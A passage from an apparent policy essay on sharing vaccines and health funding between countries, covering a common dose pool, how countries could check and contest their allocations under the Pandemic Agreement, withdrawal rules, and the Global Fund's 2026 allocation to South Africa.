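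National systems bound by shared limits therefore look most achievable for emergencies. A limit could require each country to send half of each vaccine delivery to a common pool once it has vaccinated its health workers and everyone over 60. The treaty body would divide the pool by a published formula, and each government would decide how to use its share. A fund's board seems better for continuing programmes such as malaria control because it can plan over several years. Neither arrangement would equalise health between rich and poor countries, since most resources would stay under national control.

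### How a country could inspect, contest or leave

Before joining, a country should receive the formula, the data about its own population and software that reproduces its allocation. It could then check whether a small share was due to low need, high income or a missing survey. The Pandemic Agreement would require countries to report on how they carry it out, and WHO would publish the reports, subject to confidentiality rules. The reports would show whether governments kept their promises, but the agreement includes no right to rerun an allocation.

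Its dispute procedures are also too slow for a vaccine shortage. Governments must first try negotiation or mediation, and arbitration follows only if both sides agree to it. A separate body can make non-binding recommendations. A shared allocation system would need a small panel, independent of both donors and recipients, that could rule on a data error within days. It would also need doses in reserve for successful challengers, because doses already administered can't be recovered. Holding back 5% of the 4 million doses would leave 200,000 for corrections, and the operator could release any that remained after the deadline for challenges.

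The formal process for leaving the agreement is simple. A country could give notice once the agreement had been in force for it for two years, and its withdrawal would take effect a year later. It could also join with reservations that reject particular provisions, as long as these don't defeat the agreement's purpose. The long notice period has some value because it stops a country with vaccine factories from quitting in the first week of a pandemic. But a poor country that leaves a fund loses the money, so its right to leave gives it little bargaining power. A donor's threat to leave, however, can change every country's allocation.

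The fund can also withdraw from a country. The Global Fund's (2026) allocation letter to South Africa offers up to $402,982,744 for HIV, tuberculosis and the wider health system, and also discusses the move away from the fund's support. A country in that position needs to know years ahead how much money it will lose and when, so that its treasury can replace it. If an allocation system calculated the cuts, officials would also need to keep the software and the country's own records. Otherwise, they would have to divide a smaller budget without the tools they relied on.
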